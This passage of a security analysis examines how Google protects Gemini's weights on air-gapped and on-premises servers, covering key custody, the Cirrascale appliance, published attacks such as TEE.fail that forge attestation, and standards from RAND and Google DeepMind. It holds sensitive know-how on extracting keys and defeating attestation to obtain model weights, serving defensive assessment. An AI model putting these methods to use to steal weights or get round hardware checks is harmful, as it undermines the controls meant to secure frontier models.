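The signature protects better than the checksum that Google Cloud describes for air-gapped GDC in general. An attacker who can replace a file can often replace its checksum too, but would need Google's private key to forge a signature.

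Neither method hides the package's contents, so if Gemini's weights travel this way, Google has to encrypt them separately. The customer then has an encrypted copy on a USB drive that nobody may ever collect. A model that runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs would fit on an ordinary portable drive, because the GPUs have about 1.5 TB of memory in total.

Google could also ship the racks with Gemini already on them, or send an employee with the file. It is not known to have said which method it uses. One clue is in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes*, a July 2026 notice about an urgent software fix that added a billing item "required for Gemini 2.5 Flash". At least some of what Gemini needs therefore arrives with ordinary platform updates.

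Lagonsin reported that the October 2026 update, which brought Gemini 3.5 Flash and the HGX B300 to air-gapped sites, also raised the network speed of each virtual machine from 25 to 32 gigabits per second and offered encryption for traffic between servers. At 32 gigabits per second, a virtual machine could fetch 1 TB in a little over four minutes, so a GPU server on a large site could load the weights from shared storage each time it started instead of keeping them on its own drives. It is not known whether Google does this.

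### Who checks the server and who holds the key

There are three obvious ways to release a decryption key without contacting Google. Google has not published which, if any, it uses for Gemini.

| Arrangement | How Gemini restarts after a power cut | What Google still controls | Main danger to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checking service on the site | The service verifies the attestation reports and releases the key | The service's rules, as long as the site installs updates | The site's operator runs the machine that does the checking |
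| A key locked to the server | The server recovers the key if the approved software has started | Nothing until the next update | A known flaw in the approved software stays usable |
| A key that a person brings | Somebody whom Google trusts visits the site | Every restart | Long outages, which tempt people to leave the key on site |

The checking service comes closest to what Google does for connected servers. But it would need current lists of the certificates that Intel and NVIDIA have revoked, and somebody would have to carry those lists into the site. Suppose thieves extract a processor's signing key and Intel revokes its certificate in March. A site that last loaded Intel's list in January would keep accepting reports forged with that key. A dishonest operator could also deliberately keep the newer list out.

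Air-gapped sites already keep their drive keys in a hardware security module. Google Cloud lists a cluster of three Thales CipherTrust devices for this. According to Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest*, the module also holds a separate key for each storage volume, so someone who stole a drive would have to break two layers of encryption.

But Google Cloud notes that customers can manage the volume keys themselves, so the second layer doesn't protect the weights from them any better than the first. To keep the weights from customers, Google would need a key that the site's administrators can't use, or another layer of encryption that only an attested virtual machine can remove. It may well have one of these, but no public description is known.

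Locking a key to one server makes updates harder, because new software has new fingerprints and somebody has to lock the key again to match them. The July 2026 notice describes a related accident in which some servers lost the passphrase for their encrypted operating system partition during an upgrade. They could not restart, and operators had to set them up again by hand. This didn't involve Gemini's weights, and Google did not explain how the servers stored the passphrase. But if an isolated hospital lost the key to Gemini in the same way, it would have to wait for someone to bring another.

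### Old versions and expired licenses

An air-gapped customer decides whether and when to install an update. In Fierce Network's *Air-gapped clouds fill a weird niche. Here's what you need to know*, Sachin Gupta of Google Cloud said that customers of the portable version can get updates from "a secure repository" and install them without the internet. Most customers who delay will have a good reason, such as testing the new version first. But an operator who wanted Gemini's weights could wait until researchers published a flaw in the version the site was still running, and then exploit it. On a connected server, Google could respond by refusing to approve the old version.

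Google could make the keys for air-gapped systems expire, so that a site would have to accept an update to keep using Gemini. This would require a clock that the operator can't turn back. A limit on the number of tokens would require a counter that the operator can't reset by restoring an old backup. Security chips can provide such counters, but Google is not known to use them for this.

There is also no known public explanation of how a Gemini license ends on an isolated site. Dell has advertised a single license per server, and the July notice mentions metering for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the software apparently tracks usage. Both concern payment, and neither would stop a customer from running the machine after the contract ended.

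Google Cloud Dedicated has similar issues, since 葉 reports that the local partner can block Google's updates. But air-gapped GDC has no known equivalent of Dedicated's twelve-month limit. Unless Google has an undisclosed expiry mechanism, it depends on the contract and the site's operator to get the weights back.

### The Cirrascale appliance

The most detailed public account of Gemini running offline comes from Dave Driggers, chief executive of Cirrascale, which sells the service. He explained its security to two trade publications when Cirrascale announced in April 2026 that it would host Gemini. The main source is VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), and Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) adds a few details.

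The product is a single Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, housed in Cirrascale's data center or the customer's own building. Neither publication specified the GPU generation. Google does not own the machine, according to Driggers, who said, "We own the hardware, or the customer owns the hardware."

Google's documentation of its connected server describes very similar hardware, so it is the best available check on what Driggers said.

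| Subject | Driggers's account | Google's documentation of the connected server |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Needed only to load a new version, and avoidable even then | Needed all the time |
| Location of the model | Only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power | In confidential virtual machines, which have six drives for their data |
| Response to tampering | The machine turns off and records a marker, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google | Gemini stops after 30 minutes without attestation; no marker mentioned |
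| New versions | Through a private link to Google, or on a replacement server | Downloaded from Google through the customer's firewall |

The two accounts of the connection are hard to reconcile. Cirrascale's appliance combines the hardware of the connected form with the isolation of the air-gapped one. If it runs the software Google has documented, Gemini will stop about half an hour after the appliance loses its network connection.

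Google may have given Cirrascale an undocumented version that works offline. Or Driggers may have described two products as one, since Cirrascale offers both "connected and fully air-gapped environments". A buyer needs to know whether the single server is the connected product or the air-gapped one.

#### Is the model only in memory?

"As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," Driggers told VentureBeat. This is plausible for the decrypted weights, but it can't be true of every copy on the site if the rest of the interview is also true. For customers who can never connect, Driggers said, Cirrascale will take the old server away and "a new server will show up with a new version of the model". The new server is off in transit, so either the model travels on a drive, presumably encrypted, or somebody loads it after arrival from another device, which Driggers didn't mention.

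According to Google Cloud, the connected server has six drives of 15.36 TB each, about 92 TB in all. One drive could store the full contents of the server's GPU memory more than 13 times over. That is plenty of room, but the drives might be for logs or customers' data, and Cirrascale's appliance might have different drives.

Restarts are better evidence that the drives keep a copy of Gemini. Without one, a connected server would have to download the model again after every outage long enough to shut the server down. At 1 gigabit per second, the minimum speed that Google requires, a 200 GB model would take about 27 minutes to download, and one that filled the GPUs' memory would take about two and a half hours. Google could have designed the system this way, but keeping an encrypted copy on the drives would be much more practical.

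The most likely explanation is that the readable weights exist only in memory and an encrypted copy stays on disk. Network World's report that the model "is not stored on a hard drive" would then be true only of the readable copy. It might be fair to describe the model as gone if all that remains is a file nobody can open, but the safety of the weights would then depend on where the key is, which Driggers did not say.

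If a hospital's appliance loses power overnight, Gemini can be running again within minutes without outside help only if a copy of the model and its key are both on site. If the hospital has an encrypted copy but Google keeps the key, it needs a private link to Google. If there is no copy on disk, the hospital has to open that link, have someone bring the model, or wait for another server.

The last arrangement is the most convenient for the hospital but the worst for Google, because an appliance that restarts by itself without a network will probably also restart after it is stolen. The thief would still have to defeat the hardware protection to read the weights, but could spend months trying unobserved.

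Buyers can test whether Gemini restarts without a connection by disconnecting the server from every network, then switching it off and on again. If Gemini then answers questions, a copy of the model and a way to decrypt it were both in the building. It is safer to ask Cirrascale first, because the test might count as tampering.

#### What the marker could be

Driggers's description of the tamper response is vivid but vague. "You do anything that is against confidential compute, and it's gone," Driggers said, adding that the machine then "puts in a marker" to record the violation. No known technical document describes this marker. It could be one of several things:

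- **A log entry in the management controller.** This would be easy to build, but a customer with the controller's login might be able to delete it.
- **A value in the server's security chip.** The software could read the value at every start and refuse to decrypt Gemini. The customer would find this much harder to undo.
- **A missing key.** The server could erase its only local copy of the decryption key, and would then be useless for Gemini until somebody installed a new one.
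- **An entry in Google's records.** Google could refuse to approve the server again, but this works only if the server reconnects.

The missing key fits Driggers's account best because it explains both why the machine stops working and why taking it to Cirrascale, Dell or Google could fix it. This is a guess based on a few sentences in an interview.

What triggers the marker matters more. The server needs a sensor to detect that someone has opened the case, because neither attestation nor the encryption between processor and GPU can do so. The sensor should preferably have its own battery, since an attacker can unplug the machine first. Google puts such sensors in its ordinary connected servers, but Driggers did not mention one. A device that only records signals changes neither the software nor the data, so it might leave no marker.

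VentureBeat concluded that "even physical possession of the hardware doesn't grant access" to the model. It cited no test, and Driggers's account doesn't support so strong a claim. The marker is probably most useful against a customer who experiments carelessly with the server and would then have to explain its condition to Cirrascale.

The server could also mistake a repair for tampering. If that happened when a technician replaced a broken GPU, the customer could lose Gemini for as long as it takes to send the machine away. Buyers should ask which repairs are allowed and whether Cirrascale keeps a spare.

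#### Updating by cable or by truck

A private link to Google avoids the public internet, but the appliance isn't air-gapped while connected. The connection benefits Google because it can check the server at each update and withhold the new version if something looks wrong, although it would learn little about what had happened since the previous update.

Swapping the server requires no connection. Cirrascale promises to purge the old machine before it leaves, but Driggers did not explain how the customer could verify this. Erasing the drives' encryption keys would be enough if nobody has kept a copy of them, but some agencies with classified files would still want to destroy the drives. Driggers also said prompts and answers disappear at the end of each session by default, but customers can choose to save them, so some machines will have more data to purge.

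Swaps could also become a burden. Google released new Gemini models in its own cloud in July and September 2026. A customer who wanted both releases on site would have had to exchange 113 kilograms of hardware twice in about two months, if its appliance weighed as much as the documented server. Each replacement also has to be checked, without a connection to Google, for tampering in transit.

Cirrascale adds its own software, which lets administrators give some users priority, limit their tokens and spread requests across several appliances. If this software handles prompts in readable form outside the confidential virtual machine, whoever administers it could read them. Cirrascale has not published where the software runs.

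#### Preview or finished product?

In its April press release, Cirrascale called Gemini "now available" on its platform. LaPan (2026), a member of Google's public sector business, said the same in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, published on Cirrascale's website. But Network World reported at the time that previews were just starting and that general availability would follow in late June or early July.

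There is no known announcement that this happened. The connected version was still in preview in July, so if the appliance depends on that software, it had probably missed its date. Buyers should treat the appliance as a preview unless Cirrascale can show them otherwise.

They should also ask which model they would get. Driggers told VentureBeat that the appliance runs "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, but did not name a version. On the same day, Sambi announced only Flash models for connected customers.

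## Physical attacks by someone who holds the server

Someone who holds a Gemini server can work on it in private, use whatever tools the attack needs, and try again later if the first attempt fails, whereas an intruder on the network risks discovery with every attempt.

One success is enough. Google can cut off a dishonest customer, but it can't recall weights that the customer has already copied.

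In fall 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that need this kind of access: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three target the underlying Intel and AMD technology. Nobody is known to have tried any of them on a GDC server running Gemini.

### How a device next to the processor defeats encrypted memory

A server's main memory is on removable modules beside the processor. Intel TDX encrypts data before it leaves the processor for these modules, so an interposer, a device placed between a module and its slot, can record only encrypted data.

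The encrypted data still reveals some information because current server processors use deterministic encryption. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who has learned the encrypted form of each can tell them apart without the key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this property as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

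Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it uses a device that intercepts data without altering it, which an attacker can build from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. The researchers used the device to extract the key that signs SGX attestation reports.

Battering RAM is cheaper and more intrusive. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked with the University of Birmingham, put the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. The device redirects some memory addresses while the server is running, so the attacker can replace protected data with older data or data from elsewhere. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reported that this let the researchers read and write SGX enclave memory at will and falsify the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines.

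Both attacks were on DDR4, an older type of memory. The documented Gemini server has DDR5, so its owner could not repeat them unchanged. But four weeks after WireTap became public, TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon; AMD with SEV-SNP | 5th Gen Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
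| Cost of the equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers recovered | The SGX attestation key | Readable contents of SGX enclaves | Intel's certification key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| Forged attestation | Yes, for SGX | Yes, for AMD | Yes, for SGX and TDX |

### What TEE.fail recovered

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues investigated whether a hobbyist could afford such an attack. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They carried out the attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, including outdated test instruments made for other purposes.

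Their main target was the Provisioning Certification Key. A small Intel enclave on each server uses this key to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. To make a signature, the enclave repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, choosing each one based on a few bits of the secret key. The researchers learned each entry's encrypted form, watched which ones the processor fetched, and worked out the key from a single signature.

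With that key, they could sign a report with any content. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also says the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical software fingerprints, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust level. The machine had all of Intel's current security fixes, so keeping a server up to date does not prevent the attack.

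The attack equipment could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, of which there are at least 16 when TDX is on. The researchers also had to modify the host's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. Google administers that operating system on a connected Gemini server, but the owner has the server before Google's technician arrives and could run any operating system on it until then. The attack could be carried out at that stage because the certification key belongs to the processor rather than to Gemini.

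### What it showed about NVIDIA's GPUs

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without any hardware protection while still passing NVIDIA's check. They did not break the GPU itself, and they do not report extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip or obtaining readable data from GPU memory.

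The attack works because a GPU's report doesn't identify the server that the GPU is in. Only the processor's report links the two, so an attacker who can forge it can pair the forgery with a report from a genuine GPU anywhere in the world.

This would probably work with Blackwell as well as Hopper, since the weakness is on the Intel side. There is no known physical attack on a Blackwell GPU itself, and the 2025 methods would be hard to adapt to one. The GPU's memory is inside the chip package, with no slot for an interposer. Intel's certification key passes through main memory when the enclave uses it, but NVIDIA wrote of the H100 that it destroys all copies of a GPU's secret identity key during manufacturing, except the one in the chip.

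The link between the processor and the GPU is also better protected than main memory, because its counters make repeated data look different each time it is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for the same message to produce the same encrypted data twice. NVIDIA rejected that property, but Intel's memory encryption has it.

### The replies from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel confirmed the problem but declined to treat it as a flaw. Its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the attack became public, lists 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. It also repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that Intel never designed the protection to stop them.

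AMD took the same position. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur place "basic physical attacks" within the design goals and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside them, but don't define the boundary. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory", which must not be able to leak data or code. By that wording, NVIDIA aims to stop attacks much like TEE.fail, although the paper came out in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail. But they also write that the processor's manufacturer provides the protection for host memory, and Intel excludes these attacks. Nobody covers attacks on main memory, but a buyer who reads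 only NVIDIA's paper could easily conclude that somebody does.

#### Why a fix will take new hardware

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale, cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so a real fix requires new chips.

Intel's older SGX design for PC processors was better because it changed the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel dropped it when it moved to servers with up to 1 TB. The documented Gemini server has 2 TB, about 4,000 times the old limit. Sakurai says Intel also dropped the design partly because it was slow, and concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026".

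A manufacturer may still fix a problem that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access and fell outside AMD's promises. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. The problem was in firmware, which AMD could replace.

#### Attacks that need no interposer

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack doesn't apply to the documented Gemini server, which uses Intel processors, but it shows that an attestation report can be forged without physical access.

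The Ritual engineer's post describes BadAML, an attack by the host that is older than TEE.fail and was previewed at a security conference in 2024. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the virtual machine runs with access to its private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. TDX can include the tables in its fingerprints, but according to the post, Google did not publish signed reference values for them in its public cloud. Google may handle this differently on GDC, where it supplies all of the machine's software, and this would be a good question for a buyer to ask.

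### Would the Gemini server give up its weights?

The processor in Google's parts list, the Xeon Platinum 8592+, is from the 5th generation, which Chuang and colleagues attacked. The listed memory is also the same type as in the attack. A Blackwell server would probably be no less vulnerable, because Intel's list covers every generation of Xeon with TDX that was on general sale when the attack appeared.

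An interposer wouldn't necessarily expose Gemini's weights. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary for "low entropy" data, meaning data with few possible values. A signing table fits that description, but weights don't, because Intel's cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights. Even if each weight had only 100 plausible values, eight of them would have 100⁸, or ten quadrillion, possible combinations, and the attacker would need a separate dictionary for every memory address. The weights also pass through main memory mostly while the model loads, and after that the GPUs work from their own memory.

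Sakurai is more pessimistic and assumes that such attacks expose protected memory in readable form. That is a sensible worst case for designing a defense, but Chuang and colleagues reported recovering keys rather than large amounts of data. A DDR5 version of Battering RAM could make the worst case more likely, since the original read protected memory directly, but nobody is known to have published one.

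Small secrets, such as private keys, are in more danger than the weights. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a blockchain program's SGX enclave, without using the forged attestation, and used it to get the master key for the whole network. If the virtual machine on a Gemini server uses a similar private key to receive Google's decryption key, an attacker might try to extract it the same way. Their examples were an SGX enclave and an AMD virtual machine, though, so it is unclear how easily this would work on a TDX-protected virtual machine.

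The greatest danger is a forged attestation report. If Google releases the decryption key to any server with a valid Intel report and the right fingerprints, an owner with a stolen certification key could forge a report saying that the server runs Google's software in a protected virtual machine when it actually runs something else. Google would then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the owner could read the weights without having to decrypt any memory. TEE.fail broke only the attestation, but GDC probably relies on attestation to keep the decryption key from the owner.

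Whether this would work on GDC depends on what else Google checks. A second layer of encryption on the weights wouldn't help if its key depended on the same report.

### What the heartbeat and registration still prevent

The attestation heartbeat helps only a little. Google would notice the interruption while the owner fitted the device, but the server would send a valid report when it came back online. An owner who could forge reports could also forge the responses to later heartbeats.

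The heartbeat is more useful once somebody discovers that a key has been stolen, because Intel can revoke the key's certificate and Google can then refuse the server at the next check. An air-gapped site doesn't have even this protection until somebody brings in the new revocation list.

#### Registering each processor

Registration could offer more protection if, as Sakurai proposes, an organization kept a signed list of its own processors, with the unique number that the manufacturer gave each one. Anyone checking an attestation report would then also check that the processor that produced it is on the list. This comparison took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It works even against an attacker with a stolen key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, so the key can't produce a report for another machine.

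For Google, this would rule out the easiest version of the attack, in which someone buys a similar server, extracts its key in private and uses that key to request Gemini. The attacker would have to extract the registered server's key instead.

On GDC, however, the most likely attacker already has the registered server. Sakurai's method assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the machines on the list, and leaves physical security to the organization's guards. Chuang and colleagues likewise recommend accepting only processors "known to be in physically secure locations". A customer can still reach a server in its own basement, even if the basement is very secure against burglars.

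In Intel's version of this idea, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, a server's owner signs a statement that the machine is theirs. A hospital could use it to show patients that their records are on the hospital's own hardware. It would do little for Google at a connected site, because the customer owns the server and would be vouching for itself. It would be more useful where Google or a partner it trusts operates the machine.

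Resetting the processors' SGX identity would be an inexpensive and useful precaution at every site. Intel provides a factory reset for this, and Sakurai suggests using it when an organization first deploys a machine. According to the Ritual engineer's post, the reset gives the machine a new identifier, so old endorsements stop working. If Google's technician did this during installation and Google then accepted only the new identity, any key the customer had already extracted would be useless. The customer would have to attack the server again after Gemini was on it, and Google could at least notice the interruption. Google's installation instructions don't mention a reset or any check by Google of each processor's identifying number.

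### Seals, switches, cameras and guards

The processor can't stop these attacks, so the remaining protection has to come from keeping people away from the machine. The Ritual engineer's post lists armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's own data centers. An attacker there would need several people's help to bring in equipment, fit it to a working server and collect the results, and any of those people might reveal the attack.

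A GDC site may have good guards too, but they usually work for the customer. The table shows how much guards help against a visitor, such as a dishonest repair technician, separately from how much they help against the owner.

| Measure | Who controls it | Against a visitor | Against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal on the case | Whoever inspects it | Good, if staff check it after every repair | Useful only if Google comes back to look |
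| Switch that detects an open case | Whoever receives the alarm and can edit the log | Good | Useful only if the alarm reaches Google and the owner can't suppress it |
| Cameras | Usually the owner of the building | Good | Weak, because the owner keeps the recordings |
| Guards and locks | Usually the owner of the building | Good; 15 minutes alone with the server could be enough for an attack | Almost none |
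| Server in a hosting company's building | The hosting company | Good | Good against the customer, but the host now holds the machine |
| Google's staff on site | Google | Good | Fairly good, until the owner sends them away |

Google could make the first two measures much stronger by controlling them itself. Its technician could put a numbered seal on the server and photograph it, and Google could require an inspection after any unexplained outage before Gemini restarts. An alarm with its own battery and a signed, permanent record would be even better. Driggers's account of a "marker" on the Cirrascale appliance may refer to something like this. A determined owner could still open the server, but both measures would make it harder to do so and then carry on as a normal customer.

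That may be enough to deter a hospital or a bank, which has little use for stolen weights and a lot to lose in court. It would matter much less to a government that wanted the model and did not mind losing the service. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before leaving in 2025, as saying, "No security layer has ever been bulletproof." Glaze thought the technology's real value was in making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data, whereas on GDC it has to protect the company's model weights from the customers.

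### Reported thefts

There is no known public report of anybody stealing Gemini's weights from a GDC site. A headline about "Gemini Lake", an Intel processor platform unrelated to Google's model, could mislead people looking for one. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced the extraction of a secret key from that platform. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had worked on machines without its latest fixes.

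The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Gemini has been on customers' servers for little more than a year, and Google has named only a few of those customers. A listening device may leave no trace in the server's logs, and a thief who used the model privately would give Google little reason to look for the device.

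## Judging the offer against published security standards

The best-known standard for securing model weights is a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. RAND wrote it for AI companies protecting weights in their own data centers, so it needs some adapting for a server on a customer's premises. Google DeepMind uses the scale in its safety rules.

### RAND's five levels

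RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably stop one of these groups, and includes all the measures from lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever is easy to reach |
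| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A dishonest GDC customer is closest to an insider, though it doesn't fit any of these groups neatly. A hospital, for example, has far less skill than an intelligence agency, but it has physical access to the machine, which intelligence agencies usually lack. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, so SL3 is the sensible starting point for anyone worried about the customer.

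Several of RAND's measures conflict with GDC's basic design, because every sale of Gemini on GDC puts another copy in somebody else's building. At SL3, the AI company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, approve every new full copy. The company or a high-end security firm guards the data center, rather than the building's owner. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the protected machines. If we read these rules literally, a site that the customer guards can't reach SL3.

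That reading is too strict, because RAND offered its measures as a rough guide, not a test to pass. RAND expected some companies to put models on customers' premises, but mentions this only at SL5, where it recommends a tamperproof device that holds the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. A Gemini server has to rely on confidential computing instead.

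### RAND's requirements for confidential computing

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would make weights safer. But a company can also use it in a way that protects only the customer's data. RAND therefore set three requirements for SL4:

1. The TEE protects against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not.
2. The weights are encrypted with a key that the TEE generates itself and that never leaves it.
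3. The TEE runs only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

The requirement about the key is awkward for GDC because Google trains Gemini long before the customer's server exists. A server could still meet it. The TEE would create a key pair and put the public key in its attestation report, and Google would encrypt the weights so that only the matching private key could decrypt them. The TEE would then encrypt the copy on the server's drives with another key of its own.

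A key created on the server has the usual drawback that Google can't withhold it later. If Google instead sends the key after each successful check, the arrangement fails RAND's requirement, but that should be a minor concern for a buyer. It matters more that the customer and the site's operator can't get the key.

The requirement about the code means an auditor has to consider what an attacker could do by repeating and combining permitted requests. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. An attacker could extract all the model's weights by calling it once for each.

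#### A limit on output

RAND also proposes a limit on how much data can leave the protected machines, enforced by hardware such as a slow cable. Its example limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year.

The documented connected server has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, so the limit would be at most about 56 GB per year. One of the server's 100-gigabit links could carry that in less than five seconds. Spread over a year, 56 GB is about 14 kilobits per second, or about 450 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token. That might be enough for a small clinic, but a busy server with eight GPUs can produce far more.

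RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very useful, while others thought they would hinder normal work without stopping thieves. A missing limit therefore counts less against a site than a missing protection for the key.

### What has been added since 2024

RAND's security levels remain the common reference, and in March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists, extended the highest one, SL5, in a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI companies must start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is meant for defending against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

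The draft covers a company's own research and internal use, so it has no rules for customers' sites, but it does assess the GPUs Google now uses for GDC. Thiergart and colleagues want a GPU that isolates its own memory even if the main processor is compromised, and that resists physical tampering. They found that Blackwell falls short because its isolation depends on a TEE in the main processor, and because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

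A research design called Ascend-CC removes the main processor from the parts that everyone has to trust. With such a design, a stolen Intel key would no longer be enough to fool Google about the GPU. But new hardware features take years to develop, so this won't help anyone buying a Blackwell server today.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapted the original scale into a separate five-level scale for the know-how behind AI models. This scale is also relevant to GDC because someone who broke into the TEE might learn how Google designed Gemini and makes it run efficiently.

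Around the start of 2026, Elsie Jang noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the US standards agency NIST had last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023. NVIDIA shipped its first confidential GPUs five months later, so the guidance covers only main processors. A seller's claim that a Gemini server follows this guidance may therefore not apply to the GPUs.

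### Design rules for a hostile host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) comes closer to GDC's situation. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with Google, and Pattern Labs is a security company. The paper is for anyone who wants to run a secret model on someone else's machine, specifically including machines on customers' premises.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that attackers control every machine and network outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). They also assume that the model owner, the data owner and the server operator treat one another as attackers. Most of the protection then depends on who controls the decryption key and who has checked the code.

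#### The key

The model's owner can run the key service on its own machine, in a cloud account, or inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as requiring the TEE option for SL4. They warn that if anyone else controls the key service and only software rules protect it, that party can decrypt the weights. A key service at an air-gapped site that the customer runs carries this risk.

They add some practical advice:

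- **Withdraw access from old software.** Otherwise an attacker can start an outdated version and exploit a known flaw in it, which is a particular risk at air-gapped sites.
- **Use separate keys.** If every GDC site had the same key, a thief who extracted it at one site could decrypt copies of Gemini from all the others.
- **Keep the key service offline when nobody needs it.** For a very risky model, the owner could connect the service only while a server is loading the weights.
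- **Protect encrypted copies too.** A thief can store them until a key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. On GDC, this applies to the failed drives that customers may keep.

#### The code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to read the source code of the program in the TEE, build it themselves, and confirm that the result is identical to the program on the server. Otherwise, whoever builds it could add a hidden function.

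Google might object that this would reveal how Gemini works. The paper recommends making the program a generic loader and encrypting the model's design alongside the weights. A hospital's auditor could then read the loader without learning anything valuable about Gemini. This separation may be harder in practice if Google has tuned its software closely to its models.

The paper leaves some problems on GDC unsolved. It doesn't cover the links between GPUs, which are unencrypted on Hopper. It also lists physical attacks and stolen attestation keys among the risks that come with the hardware. Its main advice for such risks is to install security fixes promptly, but the TEE.fail attack worked on a fully updated machine.

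### What Google DeepMind requires of itself

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest of the four versions on the company's website in July. Under the framework, the recommended security level for a Gemini model depends on whether the model has reached certain dangerous capabilities.

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
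|---|---|
| Add substantially to the risk of severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, or from manipulation | SL2+ |
| Speed up AI development substantially compared with its historical pace | SL3 |
| Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | SL4 |

Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to RAND's SL2. These include background checks and a team that looks for insider threats.

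A buyer therefore needs to know which of these capabilities the delivered model has. Google DeepMind assesses its main models against the thresholds. The safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, has a separate assessment for each area. Buyers should ask for the equivalent assessment of the Flash or Pro model they would get.

The framework's security rules apply to a model's weights in general, so they presumably cover a copy on GDC, though they don't mention weights on customers' premises. Google DeepMind has a lot of freedom in applying these rules. It follows RAND's goals but not its specific measures. It may also accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

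Some of Google DeepMind's reasoning also fits Google's data centers better than a customer's. For weapons, it considers SL2+ sufficient partly because the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is plausible if they have to break into Google. On GDC, a dishonest customer already has the server and could try a cheap attack such as TEE.fail, which takes considerable expertise but not the resources of a large criminal group.

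*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed SL2+ but criticized the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". The criticism also applies to GDC, because Google can decide for itself that a customer's site is secure enough, and outsiders can't check that decision unless Google publishes its reasons.

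### A procedure for judging a site

These sources can be combined into a procedure for an actual site:

1. **Choose the attacker.** A buyer may mostly care about outside hackers, while a regulator may care about the buyer.
2. **Find out who controls the room.** If that person or organization is the attacker you chose, don't count guards, cameras or locks.
3. **Identify the model** and ask which of Google DeepMind's thresholds it has reached.
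4. **Check each technical requirement** against documents for that exact form of GDC and that GPU generation.
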